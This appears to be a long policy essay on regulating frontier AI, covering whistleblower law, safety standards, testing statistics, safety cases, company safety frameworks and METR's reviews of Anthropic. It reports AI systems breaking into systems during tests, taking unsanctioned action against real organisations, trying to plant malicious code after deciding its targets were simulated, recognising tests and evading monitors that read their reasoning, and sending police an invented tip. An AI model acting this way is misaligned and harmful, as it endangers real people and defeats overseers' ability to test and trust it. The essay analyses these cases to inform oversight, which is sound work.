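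That June, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

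Anonymous whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Five senators then asked Altman about the company's employee agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

SB 53 now bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. It does not protect them if they report it to the press, and it does not mention clauses that let a company take back shares.

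### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but the researchers accuse it of putting its corporate interests before safety (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

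According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs, and that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest may explain why the company was worried about leaks, but it is not evidence against the researchers. OpenAI's public statement gave no details of the researchers' alleged conduct, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

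On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring when it answered an earlier letter in August.

Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is a fair description of what happens inside the companies, but it is a little too strong as a general claim, since outside researchers discovered the agents' posts on the German wiki.

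Even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 might not have protected them. They were probably covered employees, but the law does not protect reports to METR or Redwood Research. They would have had to show that something else, such as a warning to their managers, contributed to the dismissals. A legislature could add approved outside evaluators to the list of recipients and require the evaluators to keep what they learn secret. Researchers could then get an independent second opinion, and companies would have less reason to fear a leak.

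### Evidence from fraud

Most of the evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said the company had dismissed them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their job.

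Rewards seem to make people more willing to come forward. Someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% elsewhere. Healthcare may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) found stronger evidence that rewards deter fraud. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has offered whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties in SEC cases worth more than $1 million. Berger and Lee compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed to similar state laws, and estimated that the act made accounting fraud 12–22% less likely.

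The risk of losing their job also affects whether workers report problems. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that workers filed more complaints about workplace safety when their state raised unemployment benefits, presumably because losing their job would cost them less.

These results apply only partly to AI. Fraud is illegal and usually leaves documents that prove it, whereas an AI researcher may be predicting something that has never happened. If no law has been broken, there is no fine from which to pay a reward. Even for violations, a reward of 30% of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, far less than the shares Kokotajlo risked were worth. When a danger breaks no law, protecting people's jobs and shares seems more promising than paying them for reports.

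### Small teams and automated research

Suppose each person who sees evidence of a danger has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 64% with 20 people, 23% with five and 10% with two. For five people to reach 64%, each would have to be almost four times as likely to report.

The formula is probably too optimistic about small teams. Five founders who are friends, own most of the company and believe in what they are doing may all stay silent for the same reasons. Anonymous reporting would also give them little protection, because the contents of a report could reveal who wrote it. The EU generally requires internal reporting channels only at companies with at least 50 workers, although staff at smaller companies can still go to the authorities. Employment law would be irrelevant to a group secretly designing a weapon.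 A member who wanted to leave would need police protection and perhaps immunity from prosecution.

Automated research could reduce the number of potential whistleblowers, even at a company with thousands of employees. If AI agents design the experiments, run them and summarise the results, perhaps only two or three people, or nobody, will read the evidence of a particular danger. For example, no employee could have reported the three break-ins by Anthropic's models until the company searched its test runs.

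Whistleblower law can apply whatever the architecture of an AI system, but it still depends, less obviously, on how companies build AI. It works only if people take part in the research closely enough to notice what is wrong. A legislature could require developers to keep records that people can understand and to give enough employees the time and access to examine them, but whistleblower protection alone does not impose these requirements.

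AI agents might raise the alarm themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about apparent fraud when it had the tools to do so and instructions to act boldly. But a developer could train its agents not to report on the company. Agents can also be wrong, as when an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip, so somebody would still have to check their reports.

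### When colleagues disagree

Two competent researchers can disagree about whether a test result is an early sign of catastrophe or a harmless quirk. A "reasonable belief" standard allows for this by protecting reports that are reasonable but turn out to be wrong. Under SB 53, covered employees can use a large developer's anonymous internal channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. LawAI notes that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53's whistleblower chapter if the company identified and punished them.

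Protecting sincere disagreement means accepting some false alarms. If each of a company's 200 safety staff had a 1% chance a year of reporting a danger that did not exist, officials would receive about two mistaken reports a year. An office with its own experts could handle that number, and a mistaken report does less damage if it stays confidential than if a newspaper publishes it.

Ignoring a correct warning can lead to deaths. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next day because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision had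 not known about the engineers' objections.

SB 53 requires large developers to share internal reports with their officers and directors, but only once a quarter, which could be too late to affect a release planned for the following week. An employee can go to the attorney general sooner. But LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change their conduct.

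## Standards that set results instead of methods

A state attorney general could receive a well-founded warning about a dangerous AI system and find that the company has broken no law. Legislators could close that gap by setting a safety standard that systems have to meet, and they can write it in three ways.

A method standard requires companies to take specific actions, such as treating the timber in a wall with preservative. A management standard requires them to study their own risks, write a plan and follow it, as food manufacturers must do for contamination. An outcome-based standard sets the result and leaves the method to the company. For example, a car manufacturer can meet an exhaust limit by changing the engine, the weight of the car or the filter.

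| Standard | Example for AI | What officials check | After a paradigm shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Remove texts about biological weapons from the training data | Whether the company filtered the data | Useless for an agent that learns without text |
| Management | Assess the risk of weapons before each release and record the decision | Whether the company did the assessment and kept to its plan | Still applies, but the old ways of assessing risk may not work |
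| Outcome-based | The system must not enable an untrained person to make a biological weapon | Whether it can do so | Still applies, if somebody can measure the result |

Outcome-based standards look the most robust because they need not mention any design. They also let companies, which know their products best, choose their own precautions. US presidents of both parties have told agencies to prefer such standards. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese accepts these advantages but argues that such a rule can only be as good as the regulator's ability to monitor outcomes.

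In 2003 Coglianese and David Lazer set out when each kind of standard works best. Outcome-based standards suit problems where officials can measure the result at a reasonable cost. Method standards suit industries whose companies are much alike, because the same method will work for all of them. Where neither condition holds, they recommend management standards. The leading AI companies are fairly alike at present, but a paradigm shift could end that, and the risk of a catastrophe is hard to measure under any architecture. By these criteria, management standards, such as a duty to follow a safety framework, suit catastrophic risk from AI better than outcome-based ones do.

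### New Zealand's leaking houses

New Zealand used to tell builders in detail how to build. The Building Act 1991 replaced these instructions with a code of required results, which took effect in January 1993. For example, the code required buildings to have "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the code was meant to encourage innovation and efficiency.

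Builders began to use cladding that had worked in other countries but did not keep out New Zealand's rain. The timber behind it was often untreated and rotted once it was wet, as the NZ Herald explains. In 2009, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites the cost estimate and notes that many people see the episode as a model of how not to write this kind of rule.

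An inspector can't tell when a house is finished whether its walls will stay dry for 15 years, so builders put up thousands of similar houses before the first ones visibly failed. Local councils applied the code separately, and information about failures was slow to reach the people who could change the code. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that insurance and lawsuits did not make up for this, because nobody had identified and priced the main causes of the leaks.

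The freedom to choose a method was only part of the problem. In 1998 the national building authority accepted untreated pine as one way of meeting the code, so many builders who used it were following official advice. Officials, like the builders, had trusted a method before anyone had seen its results.

New Zealand replaced the system in 2004. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the new rules as still performance-based but more conservative. The government now licenses builders and accredits the councils that approve buildings, which adds management standards to the required results.

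The EU AI Act is worded much like the old building code. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and leaves the details to technical standards. That wording would still apply after almost any change in architecture, but it gives an inspector nothing to measure, which a regulator could avoid by setting a numerical threshold.

### How many tests show that failure is rare

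Suppose a rule allows an AI agent to exceed its permissions in at most one task in a million. If the company runs *n* independent tests and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with checking a sample of copies for dangerous ones. If the company sees no failures, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 puts the cutoff at *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

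Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the company needs about 4.7 million in total. Even then, an agent that did a billion tasks a day could exceed its permissions a thousand times a day and still meet the standard.

A short run of successes can prove little about safety, as the space shuttle shows. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Before the accident, shuttles had made 24 flights without a loss, too few to rule out a risk as high as 12% per flight. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

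AI developers can test much faster than that because they can copy the system. Three million one-hour tests would take 342 years on one machine but only four months on a thousand. Driverless cars take longer to test. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that showing a car to be as safe as human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, or more than 12 years of continuous driving by 100 cars.

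The calculation also depends on the tests resembling real use. American regulators once tested air bags only with dummies the size of an average man. The air bags passed, but they killed children and small adults in minor crashes, according to The Regulatory Review. More tests with the same dummies would not have revealed the danger.

AI agents' failure rates also vary greatly with the task. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, or about one in 12, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A company that left this kind of task out of its tests could report a very low failure rate.

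Test results also depend on reviewers noticing failures. Anthropic found a fourth break-in only in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. If a company's reviewers overlook half of all failures, a report of no failures in three million tests supports a failure-rate limit no lower than two in a million.

Finally, the formula works only if the system stays the same. After an update, the company's three million tests are of a system that it no longer sells. Most of that evidence may still be relevant if the update was small, but a regulator can't use the formula to work out how much of it is. If the system keeps learning, the figure could be out of date before the tests finish.

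### Cars and models that behave differently under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the exhaust limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Their software detected the official test and turned up the pollution controls. The cars had been on sale for years when a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of them on the road. American regulators had reason to look for this, because they had accused makers of truck engines of something similar in the 1990s.

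Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests so its cars could cheat on them, and American law already banned such software. An AI model could learn to tell tests from real use without anyone at the company intending it. A ban on deliberate cheating would do little in that case, but a limit on what the system does in real use would still apply.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside its assigned task "metagaming". It notes that metagaming is harmless in itself, but that a model would have to do it to get around monitoring.

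After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If a law had set a limit for this behaviour, GPT-6 Astra would probably have met it.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about being graded in at least half of the cases. According to Transformer, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the model and wrote that because it so often seemed to know it was being tested, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" either way. OpenAI cautioned in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that an absence of observed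 failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The problem was worse in the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as cited in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

This weakens the calculation above, although it doesn't prove that these models behave worse when they don't recognise a test. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other half count as evidence, so the company needs six million tests instead of three million. If the model recognises all of them, no number is enough. The company can't easily find out how many tests the model recognises, because it may recognise one without writing that down.

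More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests built by AISI that none of the models it tried could reliably tell from real use. AISI used its method to check whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. But AISI noted that the method might miss a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when it was confident of success. The three models also date from 2025, so the result is only weak evidence about whether GPT-6.2 Astra could tell similar tests from real use.

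A model can also mistake real life for a test. In the most serious run of the July incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by real people. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, and AISI (2026) says that no harm resulted. AISI researchers then replayed the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the replays Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

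So a regulator can't assume that test results are too flattering and add a safety margin. A model that believes nothing is real may behave worse in a test than in a hospital, or it may behave just as badly in the hospital because it believes that is a test too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. That seems right, since the software project was real.

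Regulators had a simpler remedy for cheating like Volkswagen's: in 2017 the EU added emissions tests on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is evidence gathered while systems are in use, which is valuable for everyday failures but comes too late if the first real failure is a catastrophe.

### Safety cases

When tests alone can't show that a system meets the standard, a company can be asked for a safety case, which is an argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A safety case divides that main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

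Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must show that it has found the major hazards and controlled them, but it can choose most of the methods itself.

For a test of an AI agent's hacking skills, the main claim might be that the agent will not harm any outside computer. The company could support it with three smaller claims: the test machines have no route to the internet, staff would notice within minutes if that changed, and they could shut everything down immediately. Other people can check these claims once they are written down. In May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet. This would have contradicted the first smaller claim, and a rule could have required the company to stop testing until it had repaired the argument.

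Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make about catastrophic risk:

- The system is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- It might be capable, but the controls around it would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but it would not try.
- Another AI system, which people have good reason to trust, judges it to be safe.

The argument from controls depends least on architecture, because an inspector can check whether a computer has a network cable without knowing how the agent on it learned. The argument that a system would not try to cause harm depends most on understanding the system, and the evidence for it is weaker now that some models can recognise tests. The argument from capability is somewhere in between, because a test that shows what a language model can do may not reveal everything that an agent trained in a simulated world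 can do.

But a useful system needs to be connected to something, so the argument from controls gets harder to make once the company wants to sell it. It is also harder to be sure of the controls if an agent can find security flaws nobody knew about.

A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody believes or reads. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared and approved it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. An AI company that wants to release a model next week has an even stronger reason to look only for evidence that the model is safe.

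### Numerical risk limits

A regulator can also set a maximum probability of harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death as roughly the most an industry may impose on a member of the public, and a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Limits like these don't mention any technology, and they require a government to state openly how much risk it accepts.

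Suppose a law allowed each AI system at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to a biological attack. Nobody could test this directly, so the company would have to estimate the chance of each step. It might estimate a 10% chance that a capable group tries, a 10% chance that the system could give the help the group lacks, a 1% chance that its safeguards fail, and a 10% chance that nobody else stops the attack. Multiplying these gives exactly 1 in 100,000.

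If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 8 million to 1 in 1,200. Multiplying the estimates works only if each one accounts for the steps before it. A group skilled enough to defeat the safeguards may also be better at hiding from the police, which would make the risk higher. With a new architecture, the company would have little basis for the second and third figures.

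Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) recommend that frontier AI companies define acceptable levels of risk and use them to help decide which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. They also recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on the capabilities, because risk estimates are not yet reliable enough. Capabilities are easier to measure, but choosing which ones to measure brings back some assumptions about how the system is designed.

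Aviation, which has a strict numerical limit, faces the same difficulty. Airliner manufacturers must show that a failure that would cause a crash should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing software to that level would take three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years. Regulators therefore examine how the company specified, wrote and checked the software instead of asking for its failure rate. This means the outcome-based standard for the aircraft relies on management standards for some of the aircraft's most important parts.

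### Judging a design that is new to the regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator does not understand a new design. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew too little about the software to assess it independently. This happened even though the FAA had the numerical limit, long experience and the power to refuse approval, and the software was far simpler than an AI model.

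An office with no experts on a new AI architecture could still judge part of a safety case. It could check that the company had run the tests it described and reported the bad results, and that the conclusion followed from the claims. It could inspect physical controls and ask independent researchers to look for flaws in the argument, paying them the same whatever they found. But it could not tell whether the tests had measured the right thing, and the people best able to judge that would often work for the company or a competitor.

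Legislators can decide who has the burden of proof when nobody knows whether an AI system is dangerous. If the regulator has to prove that a system is dangerous, a company can release a novel design because the regulator will have no proof. If the company has to prove that its system is safe, it can't release the design until it has that proof. The second rule, which is in effect a licensing requirement, would protect people better from irreversible harm and would not need rewriting after a paradigm shift, but it would also delay many harmless new designs. Volunteers who publish a model and then disband would ignore it, as they would any other duty to submit evidence before release.

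## Published safety frameworks and who checks them

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois chose a management standard that is much lighter than a licence. Each large developer writes and publishes its own safety rules, and can be fined for breaking them or for making false statements about them.

Anthropic published the first such safety framework in September 2023, and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, many other companies promised to write their own. A typical framework lists the catastrophes the company is worried about. For each, it sets a capability threshold, which is what a system must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. It also states which safeguards the company will use above each threshold and who decides whether to release a model.

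OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level for weapons if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then has to put safeguards in place before releasing the model. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

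### What companies must publish

SB 53 lists ten subjects a company's framework must cover, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, the security of unreleased models and the company's own use of its models. But the text in AGORA requires the company only to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company could apparently comply by stating that it rarely uses outside evaluators.

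When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York likewise requires every frontier developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's new AI office can also issue regulations (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it may be able to ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature. SB 53 inspired the Illinois law as well, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

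The EU relies more on disclosure to officials, a difference that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out when California passed its law.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Full version to the AI Office; public summary only if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Changes to the framework | Public within 30 days, with reasons | To the AI Office within five business days |
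| Report on a new model | Public by the time of release | Full version to the AI Office; public summary on the same condition |
| Serious incidents | To state officials, who produce an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | To the AI Office |

EU officials can see details in a safety framework that would help an attacker or a competitor, but outside researchers can't check it for mistakes because they never see it. Under California's rules, researchers can read the framework, but the most important parts may be left out.

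California's attorney general enforces SB 53's fines (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns in about ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion, but the Commission would have to show a breach of the AI Act itself, because the code is voluntary. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

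### Whether a framework would fit a new architecture

Supporters can argue that this kind of law sets minimum requirements that would still apply if developers began building AI in a very different way. Legislators do not have to predict the technical details, because those are in a document that the developer can rewrite in weeks. If a company covered by SB 53 switched to agents that learn in a simulated world, it would still have to set thresholds for them, protect them from theft and explain how it manages the risk of using them internally.

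However, the duty covers only catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so a company would not have to describe every risk a new system posed.

Most of OpenAI's thresholds would still make sense for a new architecture, because how an AI system learned doesn't change the harm it helps an attacker cause. The self-improvement threshold is more closely tied to today's models. One way to reach its Critical level is to produce a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. Both are language models that reason in text, and an equivalent improvement would be hard to define for a system that changed a little every day.

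Safeguards depend more on the architecture. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework proposed automatically monitoring a model's written reasoning, which would be impossible if the system did not write out its reasoning.

The evidence that a system is safe may be what depends most on how the system is built. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models under its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models and what it knows about its training methods. That experience and knowledge would not help much with the first model of a new kind. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger. The report also discusses keeping models in closed environments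 and reviewing the code they write, precautions that could apply to almost any agent.

California's law might not make a company fix an outdated framework quickly. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". Suppose a company reviews its framework in January and releases a new kind of system in March. It could run tests designed for chatbots, truthfully publish the reassuring results, and wait until the following January to consider whether the tests suited the new system. The attorney general might call the published results misleading, but the company could answer that it had acted in good faith.

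The EU code is better on this point. A company that signed it must reassess its framework if it plans changes to model development that could foreseeably make the risk unacceptable. The company makes the first judgement about what is foreseeable, but the AI Office can ask it to explain that judgement.

### Scores and alleged breaches

Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on risk, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to look systematically for unknown risks. The failure to look for unknown risks is the most worrying for a paradigm shift, since a new architecture is likely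 to bring risks that nobody has identified.

These scores rate what the frameworks say, and a company might be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring conduct by checking what 16 companies had publicly done to keep the promises they made to the White House in 2023. The companies' average score was just over 50% overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights. Companies got no credit for anything they had done in secret, though, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

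The best-known allegation of a breach under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. As far as is publicly known, the allegation has not led to a fine. The case is awkward for this kind of law because OpenAI benefits from the ambiguity of a rule it wrote itself.

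A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised the framework as weaker than the policy and said it contained no binding provisions on internal use. He also objected that the latest version of the policy had dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show the risk was under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

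Amodei has a point, since a company that could be fined for every departure from its plans might be slow to adopt better ones. But courts may not be able to enforce the promises the public has heard most about. SB 53 allows a company to adopt a weaker framework but requires the company to publish and justify it. The 30-day period for publication appears to let a company change a rule, release a model under the new version and announce the change a few weeks later.

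### When publication changes behaviour

Publication has improved safety in some other fields. US water suppliers must give their customers a yearly report on water quality, and the larger ones must mail it. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied suppliers in Massachusetts and found that having to mail the reports cut violations of drinking water rules by 30–44%. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) examined a US law that made companies include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, but injuries still fell by about 13% compared with mines whose owners were not subject to the law, presumably because investors and managers paid more attention to the records in financial reports.

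Publication can also improve the published figures more than the thing they measure. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the data and found no clear effect on illness. The earlier study had found a fall because a salmonella outbreak made the years before the grades look unusually bad.

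David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania led doctors to avoid the sickest patients, and that very ill patients did worse. An AI company could similarly improve its published results by not looking hard for dangerous capabilities.

Bennear (2007) also studied a closer parallel to safety frameworks. Fourteen US states required factories to write their own plans for reducing toxic pollution, and their reported releases fell more than those of factories elsewhere. Every factory had to report its releases each year in the same units, so outsiders could see whether the plans were working. AI companies, however, choose their own thresholds and tests, and catastrophic risk has no measure that a customer could compare as easily as pounds of a chemical.

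In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes a similar objection to the enthusiasm for auditing. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra thinks outside checks are valuable but that companies should first publish the evidence, so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

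### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside checks so far are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary.

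Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

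METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably have been too reassured.

METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

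METR had much more access for its next assessment, on AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters because the threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare, and a company can keep reporting low risk until shortly before the risk becomes high.

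Readers cannot judge most of the evidence for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where important evidence was missing. This is a reasonable compromise if people trust METR, which has to do much of the checking that publication was meant to let everyone do.

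METR had previously accepted a conclusion while criticising the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed only because other evidence, including its own tests, had appeared since the model's release. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also drew some of its confidence from the weeks the public had already spent using the model. Nobody would have that kind of evidence before the first system with a new architecture was released.

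Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the review begins. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting test transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Who chooses the auditor

An evaluator that depends on a company's permission may be reluctant to upset that company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could take away any power it has, and that its social ties would disqualify an accountant. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. METR (2026) assessed the model Mythos 5.1 without pay in September, and Anthropic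 could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. These terms answer part of Gyges's criticism, but Anthropic still decides whether to give METR access. METR's published disagreements are some evidence that it can be candid despite this.

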